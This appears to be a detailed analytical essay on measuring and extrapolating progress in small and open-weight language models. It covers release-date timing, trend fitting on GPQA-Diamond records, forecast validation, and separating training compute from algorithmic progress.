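Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced Phi-2 at the company's Ignite conference in November 2023, as Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* shows. Microsoft's *One year of Phi*, a 2025 post marking the anniversary of Phi-3, introduced Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. Mistral announced Small 4 an hour after announcing a partnership with Nvidia, according to the timestamps in Mistral AI's news feed.

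These dates are consistent with releases timed for marketing, but none of the companies said it had held back a finished model for the occasion. Microsoft may just as well have finished the reasoning model in April and noticed that the anniversary was near.

Announcements can also lead a dataset to record the wrong release date. Epoch AI dates Phi 3 Medium to 23 April 2024, but only Phi-3 Mini, the first of three planned models, was available that day, according to The Verge's *Microsoft launches Phi-3, its smallest AI model yet*. Phi 3 Medium followed on 21 May, at Microsoft's Build conference. Using the later date shortens the interval before Phi 4 from 233 days to 205 and raises the gain from 3.2 to 3.6 points per month.

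Disagreements of this size are common. Mistral's feed dates Mistral 7B to 27 September 2023, while Epoch AI dates it to 10 October. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to August 2026, while Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* gives 4 September. Lambert may have meant the whole GLM-5.3 family, since GLM-5.3-Flash came out on 26 August.

#### Rivals' launches

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents on home computers, on 10 August 2026, and Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B within days. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* notes that the two models had the same licence and intended use, but nothing on record shows that Alibaba hurried its release in response to Meta's. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the release of Qwen3.8-Max's weights as an answer to another rival, Kimi K3, but this is the writer's interpretation, since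 Alibaba gave no such reason.

Several releases in the same week are weak evidence that developers are reacting to one another. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) presented the open models that several Western companies released in the week before 7 October 2026 as part of a race. GLM-5.3-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out on the same day, 26 August. But Interconnects lists at least 11 open-weight releases in the 13 days from 24 August to 5 September, and if developers had picked those dates at random, the chance of at least two releases sharing a day would have been over 99%. A developer moving a release date it had already announced would be stronger evidence.

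#### Families and missing models

Developers often release a whole family together or in quick succession. Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 family in three stages: the largest model on 16 February 2026, the 27-billion-parameter model and two others on 24 February, and four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters on 2 March. Small models generally take less computing to train, so the smallest may have been ready before the flagship. The release dates can't confirm this, because a small model distilled from a larger one can't be trained until the larger one is ready.

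Some models are never released. Qwen's comparison includes a Qwen3.7-Plus, which scored 90.3% on GPQA-Diamond, but no Qwen3.7 with 27 billion parameters. Alibaba may have trained one without releasing it, or may never have trained one. Either way, the 27-billion-parameter series jumps from 3.6 to 3.8, so the interval between releases is longer than it would be if Alibaba had released that size in every generation.

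### Correcting for timing

#### Interpolating between record models

An analyst can remove the effect of the window by drawing straight lines between the scores of successive record models and reading off a value for every day. In the invented series with a release every nine months, any 12-month window between the first and last releases then shows a gain of 13.3 points.

Mistral Small's record models are versions 2, 3 and 3.2. Version 3.1 is excluded because it scored lower than version 3. Interpolation gives a rate of 22 points a year between versions 2 and 3, and 12 points a year between versions 3 and 3.2.

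Some of the interpolated values are scores that no model had reached. On 17 March 2025 the line is at 47.8%, but no Mistral Small had scored that high. A measure of what users could actually run should hold the last record until a better model appears, which produces steps instead of a slope. Interpolation also can't provide values after the latest record, because the next point is still missing. The 276 daily values come from three models and so amount to only three observations, which means any confidence interval has to be based on the models, not the days.

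#### Keeping one model per generation

An analyst can stop variants from dominating the fit by keeping one model from each generation, chosen by a rule set in advance, such as the highest-scoring reasoning model below 40 billion parameters. Alternatively, the analyst can keep all the variants and give each generation the same total weight. In the six-variant example above, both methods bring the estimate back to 15.2 points a year.

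Deciding what counts as a generation is harder. If Mistral Small 3, 3.1 and 3.2 are one generation, the rate since version 2 is 22 points a year using the first of them and 17 using the best. Qwen3.8 has the same architectural foundation as Qwen3.5, which would justify treating versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 as one generation. The family would then have three steps instead of five. Version numbers are partly a marketing decision, so an analyst should report the rate under more than one reasonable definition.

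#### Dating models by the end of training

Using the date when training ended would remove the wait, but developers rarely publish that date. The last date covered by a model's training text is easier to find, but it comes before the end of training by an unknown margin. Even a developer's own records may not give a single date, as Mistral's extra three weeks of training show. If only the most open developers publish their dates, an analysis that relies on those dates would also leave out other developers' models.

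When the dates are missing, an analyst can still calculate how much the wait could affect the estimated doubling time. The densing law's 7.4 doublings, for example, took 26 months by release date. If the wait grew or shrank by up to four months over that period, the models represent between 22 and 30 months of progress, and the true doubling time is between 3.0 and 4.0 months. This rough calculation uses only the ends of the series, but it shows that an unknown change in the wait can matter as much as the difference between the two published versions of the law.

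#### Giving each family its own baseline

Developers may also have different habits. If one always waits a month and another always waits five, their models lie on parallel lines, and a single line through all of them can have the wrong slope. The usual remedy is to fit

*S* = *a*_f + *b* · *t*

where *a*_f is a separate starting level for each family *f* and *b* is a slope they share. Each family's constant wait then affects only its own starting level. Sturgeon and Chan used controls of this kind when they checked the flat trend in factual recall.

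Excluding Phi 4 Reasoning Plus and Gemma 4, which switch modes, leaves 14 models in the table above. A single line fitted to all 14 rises by 26 points a year, but giving each family its own baseline lowers the rate to 21 points a year. All the remaining 2026 releases are from the Qwen series, which consists of high-scoring reasoning models, so part of the single line's slope reflects differences between families rather than progress over time.

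Even the lower figure mostly reflects Qwen, which has the longest series and about three quarters of the weight. Family baselines also can't correct for a wait that changes within a family, and they leave out progress that arrives with a new developer. A family with only one model, such as Muse Glimmer, has no effect on the shared slope, even if that model is far better than anything before it.

### Whether a few months matter

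One can reply that release timing makes little difference in a long series. Waits of a few months are short compared with several years of progress, and nobody should expect a trend to predict a release to within six months.

This reply is largely right about the slope of a long series. A wait can't shrink below zero, so a developer that once waited six months can add at most six months of apparent progress by waiting less, however long the series continues. A four-month change in the wait distorts the rate by 17% over two years but only 7% over five. A correction of that size might change the densing law's exact doubling time, but it wouldn't overturn the claim of an elevenfold gain in a year.

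The reply is weaker for the series available for small models. Mistral Small's four releases span nine months, so a two-month change in the wait before release would alter the estimated rate by about 22%. Lags are even more sensitive. If small models trail the frontier by seven months and the wait changes by three months for only one group, the measured lag becomes four or ten months, even though training has not sped up or slowed down for either group.

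For some purposes the release date needs no correction. People planning for the misuse of open-weight models need to know when anyone can download a model with a given ability, which is the date of its release. Someone studying how quickly training methods improve needs the training date instead, because safety tests can delay a release without changing the methods used to train the model.

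## Fitting and extrapolating a short series

Even with correct dates and a clean test, an analyst usually has only a handful of small models to fit a trend to. Epoch AI's single-card data contain a comparatively long series of 13 models, each of which set a new record on GPQA-Diamond between October 2023 and July 2025. A straight line fits their scores very closely, but extending it would put small models above 100% by April 2026.

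### Thirteen records and a straight line

The table lists every model in Epoch AI's data that has up to 40 billion parameters and scored higher than all earlier models within that limit. Because the same limit applies to the whole period, the table includes some models, such as Qwen2.5 32B, that were above Epoch AI's own limit when they came out.

| Record model | Developer | Release date | Score | Distance from the line (points) |
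|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 10 October 2023 | 18% | +2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 18 April 2024 | 30% | −3.2 |
| Phi 3 Medium | Microsoft | 23 April 2024 | 33% | −0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 24 June 2024 | 36% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Alibaba | 17 September 2024 | 47% | −0.6 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 56% | +1.6 |
| Phi 4 | Microsoft | 12 December 2024 | 57.5% | +1.8 |
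| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | DeepSeek | 22 January 2025 | 62% | +2.4 |
| s1.1-32B | Stanford University and partners | 11 February 2025 | 63.6% | +2.1 |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | LG | 19 March 2025 | 66.1% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | 66.8% | −2.0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | Microsoft | 30 April 2025 | 68.9% | +0.1 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | LG | 15 July 2025 | 74% | −2.0 |

With *t* in years since 10 October 2023, the least-squares line is

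*S* = 15.2 + 34.5 · *t*

The line rises 34.5 points a year and accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the scores (*R*² = 0.985). It reaches 100% on 26 March 2026.

### How precisely the points fix the slope

The standard error of a slope measures how much the estimate would typically vary if chance had scattered the points differently around the same line:

SE(*b*) = *s* / √Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

Here *s* is the typical distance of the points from the line, and the sum is the total of each release date's squared distance from the average date *t̄*. For the 13 models, *s* is 2.28 points and the square root of the sum is 1.76 years, so the standard error is 1.3 points a year. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.2 standard errors either way, from 31.7 to 37.4 points a year.

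By this formula, lengthening the series reduces the standard error more than adding models does. Doubling the number of models over the same 21 months would shrink the standard error by about 30%, while spreading the same 13 models over 42 months would halve it.

Epoch AI used a bootstrap to compute its intervals. The researchers drew models at random from their list, allowing repeats, and refitted the line. They did this 500 times and took the middle 90% of the slopes as the interval. Like the formula, this method treats every model as a separate piece of evidence, so it doesn't account for some models being near copies of each other.

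The scores follow the line suspiciously closely. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, so a single score has a sampling error of about 3 points. Epoch AI gives 2.6 to 2.7 points for several models it tested itself. If those errors were independent, the 13 scores should scatter by at least that much even around a perfectly straight trend, but they scatter by only 2.3 points.

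Part of the explanation is that every model answered the same questions. If those questions happen to be hard, all the scores fall together and the whole line moves down. The rest may come from looking only at record scores, which leaves out models that missed a record through bad luck.

### Why 13 records are worth fewer than 13 observations

As with the densing law, part of the close fit comes from using records, which can never fall. Suppose 13 models came out at random intervals, with random gains unrelated to the length of the wait. If the waits and gains each had a standard deviation about equal to their mean, a straight line would typically account for around 90% of the variation. An *R*² of 0.985 is better than that, but the fair baseline is 0.9 rather than zero.

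A high *R*² is also easy to get with few data points. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used models' benchmark results to predict the length of task they could complete. Scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath gave an *R*² of 0.97, against 0.85 for a measure that combined 38 benchmarks. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured task length, so they didn't conclude that FrontierMath was the better predictor. The median *R*² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

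Four of the 13 models also started from the same Qwen2.5 32B parameters and differ in their later training: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B and QwQ 32B Preview, DeepSeek's small model, and s1.1-32B. The record rose from 47% to 63.6% between September 2024 and February 2025, and Phi 4 was the only model with a different origin to set a record in that period. DeepSeek's large R1 model was also the teacher for both DeepSeek's small model and s1.1-32B.

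Only eight developers or groups set the 13 records, and Microsoft, Alibaba and LG set eight of those records. Whatever made one model better than the trend, such as a good teacher or a new training method, probably helped the same developer's next model too. The distances in the table are consistent with this, since four models in a row lie below the line and the next five lie above it.

An analyst can estimate how much this matters. If a fraction *ρ* of each model's distance from the line carries over to the next model, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly

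√((1 + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*))

With *ρ* = 0.5, the factor is 1.7 and the interval widens to about 30 to 39 points a year. Thirteen data points are too few to estimate *ρ* well, so reporting the interval for several values of *ρ* is safer than picking one.

### Leaving out models and developers

Removing each model in turn and refitting the line shows whether the trend depends on any one of them. Here the slope stays between 33.8 and 36.3 points a year. Removing all of one developer's models is a harder test, because they share staff, data and methods. It also changes the list of records, since a weaker model may now be the best of its time. Without LG, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 becomes the last record, at 71%.

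| Change to the series | Slope (points a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5 |
| Without Mistral 7B | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B scored at 25% instead of 18% | 32.1 |
| Without Llama 3 8B | 33.8 |
| Without Microsoft | 34.3 |
| Without Alibaba | 35.1 |
| Without LG | 33.2 |
| Without any model built on Qwen | 34.3 |
| With Epoch AI's lower size limit for the early models | 34.6 |

Mistral 7B affects the fitted line most because it comes six months before any other record. Its score of 18% is suspicious because every question has four options, so guessing should get about 25%. Epoch AI explains that models can score below the guessing rate if they don't give their answers in the required format, which earns no points. If the 18% partly measures formatting, the line starts too low. Raising the score to 25% and deleting the model are both defensible, and the resulting slopes differ by four points a year.

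Apart from that, the slope is stable, so one lucky model or one company is unlikely to have created the rise. But removing one thing at a time can't reveal a problem that all the models share. All 13 were scored on a test with the same ceiling, and the whole field was moving to reasoning models and longer training at the time.

### A slowdown that may be noise

The scores rose from 47% to 62% in the 127 days from 17 September 2024 to 22 January 2025, a rate of 43 percentage points a year. Over the next 174 days they rose by 12 points, a rate of 25 points a year. Someone comparing the two periods might conclude that progress on small models had slowed by two fifths.

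Each rate depends on two scores, though, and each score has sampling error. The rates differ by 18 points a year, and the standard error of that difference is about 21 if the sampling errors are independent. The models answered the same questions, so the true standard error is probably smaller, but it would have to be less than half as large for the slowdown to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

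Some of the slowdown also comes from the scale. Converting the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, gives more weight to each point as scores approach 100%. On that scale the rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.17 a year.

### The shape of the curve matters more than the slope

Fitting the trend to log-odds keeps it from passing 100%, as a straight line through the scores eventually would. Refitting the trend to all 13 models this way gives a slope of 1.51 a year, so the odds of a right answer double about every 5.5 months. The fit is slightly better than before, with an *R*² of 0.991.

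Within the observed period, a straight line and a logistic curve are nearly indistinguishable. Epoch AI considers a logistic curve, which is a straight line in log-odds, more appropriate for capped scores, but used straight lines for simplicity and found highly similar results. Using straight lines is reasonable for estimating an average lag within that period. The two curves also remain close for a while after it. Fitted only to the eight records up to January 2025, both give 77% for 15 July 2025, when the actual record was 74%.

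The fitted curves diverge when extended further. The table compares four of these extended curves with small models released later. One curve is fitted only to the six records from January 2025 onwards. Another is bounded between 25%, the score expected from guessing, and an assumed ceiling of 97%. It leaves out Mistral 7B because that model scored below 25%.

| Curve | 24 February 2026 | 2 April 2026 | Mid-August 2026 |
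|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 13 models | 97% | 101% | 113% |
| Straight line, last six models | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Log-odds, 13 models | 89% | 90% | 94% |
| Log-odds between 25% and 97%, 12 models | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Actual score | 86% | 86% | 89% |

The actual scores are from Qwen3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B. Artificial Analysis, which also supplied most of the small models' scores in Epoch AI's table, measured 86% for both earlier models. The 89% for Qwen3.8 27B is Alibaba's own figure. Another small model may have scored higher by those dates, in which case the curves were somewhat more accurate than the table suggests.

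The straight line through all 13 models predicted badly. Its 95% prediction interval for February, which allows for both the uncertain slope and the scatter of individual models, runs from 91% to 104%, but the actual score was 86%. The log-odds curve did much better but was also too high each time. Its interval for mid-August runs from 93% to 95%, well above the actual score of 89%. Both intervals were too narrow because they were calculated as if the shape of each curve were certain.

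A curve with a floor and a ceiling gave a worse forecast here than plain log-odds, although its assumptions are more realistic. Ho and colleagues note that multiple-choice scores start at the guessing rate and that errors in a benchmark can keep them below 100%. Llama 3 8B scored only 5 points above the floor, where a 3-point error changes the log-odds by at least 0.5, and that uncertain score helps make the whole curve too steep.

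The choice of tester adds a few more points of error. Epoch AI measured 82% for Qwen 3.5 Flash, a sibling of Qwen3.5 27B. The log-odds curve is 7 points too high against that score, instead of 3.

By late 2026, GPQA-Diamond could measure little further progress. Artificial Analysis lists a best score of 96.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

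### Eight curves compared on frontier models

Comparing curves by how well they fit the past favours flexible ones, which can bend to follow noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared them by how well they predicted data they hadn't seen. The study covers frontier models, so its results don't carry over directly to small ones, but the method does. Its eight candidates, from slowest to fastest implied growth, were:

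| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for all others |
| Line with a possible break | one line, or two joined at a date chosen from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* · ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 |
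| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b* · e^(*ct*) |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) |

The hyperbola rises without limit as the date approaches *t*₀, so anyone who extends it to *t*₀ will forecast infinite ability on that date.

The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a series, starting with at least four or five points, and used it to predict everything later. They then added one observation at a time, fitting and predicting again until the data ran out. This method, called expanding-window validation, tests how well each curve forecasts without access to later data. Before comparing the curves, the researchers chose their main score, the average error over the six months after the last fitted observation.

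They applied this to four measures of capability. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The second was the logarithm of a model's time horizon, as estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The other two were an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

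They also prepared the data in four ways to test whether the choice affected the results. The series contained record models only, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, or daily values interpolated between records to correct for release timing. The main conclusions held in all four cases.

Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, and fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others had. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't focused on in training. But the data included only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

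Epoch AI couldn't settle on one growth curve, even where acceleration was clear. The researchers dropped single observations, or a tenth of the daily values at a time, and checked whether the best curve changed. On any one measure, several accelerating curves did almost as well as the best. All of them show progress speeding up, but their forecasts differ widely.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

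The small models' GPQA-Diamond scores show no such acceleration. Separate fits give 33.5 points a year (1.54 in log-odds) for the six standard models and 27 points a year (1.20 in log-odds) for the seven reasoning models. This is poor evidence that small reasoning models improve more slowly, because there are so few models and the benchmark has a maximum score. But the frontier's two- to threefold speed-up may not apply to small models, and would need to be checked before being used for them.

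Epoch AI later extrapolated the frontier trend with a prediction interval, using data from 1 September 2026. A line through 13 record-setting reasoning models rises by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 6 for earlier models. Extending the line to 1 January 2027 gives a score of 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score and scatter around the line, but not for a possible change in the trend's slope.

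The best score on the index has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's model comparison. The central line doesn't reach 173 before 2027, and the upper end of the interval passes it only around 20 October 2026. A model that scored 173 before that date would have been above the whole interval.

### The open-weight lag that should have vanished

We can extrapolate a lag as easily as a score. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured how many months open-weight models of any size trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. He found that the lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024. His fitted line reached zero around 3 December 2026, roughly six months after he wrote.

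He meant the title as a warning. He then repeated the exercise on all 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis had data. The average lag stayed almost flat throughout, at just under five months. Much of the change came from coding, where the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, it had grown moderately.

Anyone who starts with 18 series and shows only one can find a striking trend. The line was a sound description of that index, but it would have been a mistake to treat one index as open-weight progress in general and to assume that the lag would keep falling at the same rate until it disappeared.

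By Raschka's count, open-weight models lagged closed ones by 93 days on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model scored 337 and the best closed one 368. His figures for earlier releases show no steady decline in the lag. Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64.

This isn't a strict test of the forecast, because the index is different. Raschka avoided the Intelligence Index for comparisons over time because the evaluations behind it change between versions. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 when Willison wrote about it in August 2026, but Artificial Analysis now reports a score of 20 for the same model on version 5.0.2. Even for the same models, a lag calculated on the new version could differ from one based on the version Dborin used. Still, a result of about three months is hard to reconcile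 with a lag of zero, and is shorter than the flat average of five.

### Making a forecast that can fail

Suppose an analyst in July 2025 had the 13 GPQA-Diamond records and wanted to forecast the best small model's score for 24 February 2026, seven months ahead. That horizon is a third of the length of the series. Epoch AI chose six months for its comparison, as a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and having enough later data to check the forecast.

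The analyst would fit several curves before choosing any. The four in the table above give 88% to 97%. Adding 5 points on either side, about two standard errors of a single score at that level, widens the range to 83% to 100%. This is much less precise than "97% by February", but it includes the actual score of 86%. The example was written with that score already known, so it illustrates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

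Small uncertainties in a slope can become very large by the end of a long forecast. Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended the trend to October 2028 and converted the result into the length of task a model can complete, which gave 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive and noted that it ignores whatever is driving the trend.

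The analyst also has to decide in advance what would count as a failure. A best score below 83% would count against all four curves. The analyst must also specify the tester, because Artificial Analysis's 86% is a success, while Epoch AI's 82% for the sibling model would be a narrow failure. The forecast should also allow for the gaps between releases. These averaged 54 days between records in the series, but one lasted more than six months, so a shortfall on a given day might only mean that the next model was a few weeks away.

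This forecast's range ends at the test's maximum score, so a result could have fallen below the range but not above it. The forecast could therefore have revealed a slowdown but not an acceleration. A new forecast would need a test where scores could fall on either side of the range, such as the programming benchmark DeepSWE, on which Qwen3.8 27B scored 42%. The range would have to be wider because fewer small models have been tested on DeepSWE.

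## Separating training compute from better methods

Small models have improved partly because developers now train them on far more text while keeping them about the same size.

### More training at the same size

Meta trained its smallest Llama-1 model, which has 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens in 2023. In 2024 it trained that model's Llama 3 successor, which has slightly more parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using more than 15 times as much compute.

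| Model | Year | Parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Training compute (10²² operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | 2023 | 6.7 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 | 15 | 72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2025 | 3.8 | 5 | 11 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 2025 | 2.6 | 10–12 | 16–19 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 8.2 | 36 | 177 |
| LFM2.5 350M | 2026 | 0.35 | 28 | 6 |

The last model, from Liquid AI, has about a twentieth of Llama-1 7B's parameters but took more compute to train. Its token count comes from a newsletter on open models, which calls it the most overtrained model its writers know of.

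Training token counts don't rise with every release. Microsoft used only 5 trillion tokens for Phi-4-mini and concentrated on the quality of the text, according to KDnuggets' *Best Small Language Models on Hugging Face Right Now*. Arcee used 10 trillion for its two smaller Trinity models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The count isn't public for some of the most important recent models. Alibaba did not disclose Qwen3.5's training data, according to *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers*, so outsiders can't calculate its training compute.

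Llama 3 8B is much better than Llama-1 7B and needs slightly more memory, but Meta used 18 times as much compute to train it. Gains at a fixed model size can therefore include the effect of more training compute. With the invented constants from the densing-law example and a text exponent *β* of 0.3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the reference recipe would reach a capability density of 1.75 just by training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion.

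### What a trend over time includes

Suppose a model's score depends on its training compute and on the methods available when its developer trained it:

*S* = *a* + *β* · *c* + *γ* · *t* + *e*

Here *c* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and *t* the date in years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds *β* points, better methods add *γ* points a year, and *e* covers everything else. Compute also grows over time:

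*c* = *c*₀ + *g* · *t* + *v*

where *g* is its growth per year and *v* is the amount by which a model's compute differs from the trend. Putting the second equation into the first gives

*S* = (*a* + *β* · *c*₀) + (*γ* + *β* · *g*) · *t* + (*β* · *v* + *e*)

If *v* and *e* are unrelated to the date, an analyst who fits scores to dates alone will get a slope of *γ* + *β* · *g*. Statisticians call the extra term, *β* · *g*, omitted-variable bias.

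Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, compute grows tenfold every two years, and better methods add 3 points a year. Then *β* = 10, *g* = 0.5 and *γ* = 3, so scores rise by 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 8 points a year. If developers stopped increasing training compute, scores would rise by 9 points over the next three years, but an analyst who had attributed all 8 points a year to better methods would forecast 24.

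The slope can also understate how fast methods are improving. This happens when *g* is negative because the models in a series get smaller and take less compute to train each year.

### Why adding compute to the regression may not be enough

Including compute in the regression cannot separate its effect from that of better methods if compute rises at a perfectly steady rate, so that *v* is always zero. The data then determine only the sum *γ* + *β* · *g*. In the example, 10 points per tenfold increase in compute plus 3 points a year from methods fits as well as 16 points per tenfold increase and nothing from methods, or no effect of compute and 8 points a year from methods.

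A high correlation between compute and date makes the estimates imprecise, even though the correlation is never perfect in real data. If the correlation is *r*, the standard error of *γ* is 1/√(1 − *r*²) times what it would be with no correlation, or 2.3 times as large at *r* = 0.9 and 7.1 times at *r* = 0.99. With only a dozen record models in a series, either increase would leave the estimate of *γ* too imprecise to be useful.

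A large sample with very different budgets at each date does much better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. They converted the scores to log-odds and estimated the effects of compute, release period and developer together. Tenfold compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. Models from the last period scored 0.69 higher than those from the first at equal compute and with developer differences removed, which is worth

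10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

times as much compute. The periods lie about 20 months apart, so the compute needed for a given score halved roughly every 7 months.

That progress doesn't look steady, though. The advantage had already reached 0.70 in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and didn't grow after that. The standard errors of 0.18 and 0.13 are large enough that the true path could be smoother. Many of the models are also fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use to answer.

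Compute can rise because a model gets bigger or because it trains on more text, and the two needn't have the same effect. A family released in several sizes on one day mostly shows what size does. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study relied on such families, with only 12 Llama models, to estimate how much capability extra compute brings. From this it estimated that compute needs fell about sixfold a year, but the 95% intervals ranged from twofold to 50-fold across model families, according to Epoch AI's survey. For small models, whose size hardly changes, the extra compute comes from text. It is safer to give parameters and tokens separate coefficients:

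*S* = *a* + *β*_N · log *N* + *β*_D · log *D* + *γ* · *t*

### Halving every eight months, 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate of progress at fixed compute comes from an earlier period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and measured how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection of news articles. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each training token count for more every year. Leaving out a constant for the loss that no model can avoid, their equation is

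*L* = (*A* / *N*^*α*) · e^(−*α*_year · *t*) + (*B* / *D*^*β*) · e^(−*β*_year · *t*)

The ratio *α*_year / *α* is the yearly growth in the effectiveness of each parameter, and *β*_year / *β* is the same for each token. Their sum is the yearly growth in the effectiveness of compute, which corresponds to the halving time of 8.4 months mentioned earlier. Even so, "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" attributes 60 to 95% of the total improvement to larger models and more text. It also warns that the contributions are hard to separate because researchers introduced better methods and larger budgets at the same time.

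Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out another problem that including compute in the equation doesn't solve. Developers choose how much text to train on after seeing how good their methods are. A developer with excellent methods might lead the field with a modest dataset and see no reason to use more, while a developer with weaker methods has to compensate with more text. Extra text would then look less useful than it is. Since the yearly rate is *β*_year divided by *β*, underestimating *β* makes progress in methods look too fast. If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, progress looks too slow.

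Some evidence supports the first case. Controlled experiments that hold methods fixed give a *β* of about 0.37, while the 2024 study got about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill concluded that the study may overstate progress by a factor of about nine, which would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to more than six years. But the experiments differ from the study in other ways, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when methods and dataset size had a correlation of −0.5, and at 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, later called the objection "potentually quite a devastating rebuttal" in his survey for Epoch AI.

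### Equal compute and old recipes

Comparing models with equal training compute and different release dates avoids part of the problem, because compute can't explain the difference between them. Epoch AI compares gpt-oss-20B with GPT-3, which was released five years earlier and took about the same training compute. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, which implies that methods improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. But one pair is weak evidence, because efficiency varies widely between models. After removing the effects of developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Newer models have also had more practice with MMLU's format.

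Retraining old recipes is the cleanest way to separate compute from methods, because the researcher sets the compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, at budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo-2, a 2025 model, saved a factor of 3.7 in compute. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text saved a factor of 12. Changing both together saved a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. This is well below the product of the separate savings, about 44, so the two improvements partly overlap.

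At an improvement of 1.57-fold a year, the compute needed for a given score halves only every 18 months. This rate probably understates progress in the models people use. Training Llama 3 8B took about 70,000 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments, and Patel and Han expect some methods to help only at larger scales. Their experiments also exclude synthetic text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

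Compute and better methods are harder to separate when the methods help more at larger scales, because the equation with separate terms for compute and date no longer holds. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used a range of compute levels to retrain the LSTM, which was standard until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. After extending the trend to 2023 compute levels and adding other innovations, they estimated that the compute needed had fallen 3,360-fold since 2012. Most of that reduction came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training text.

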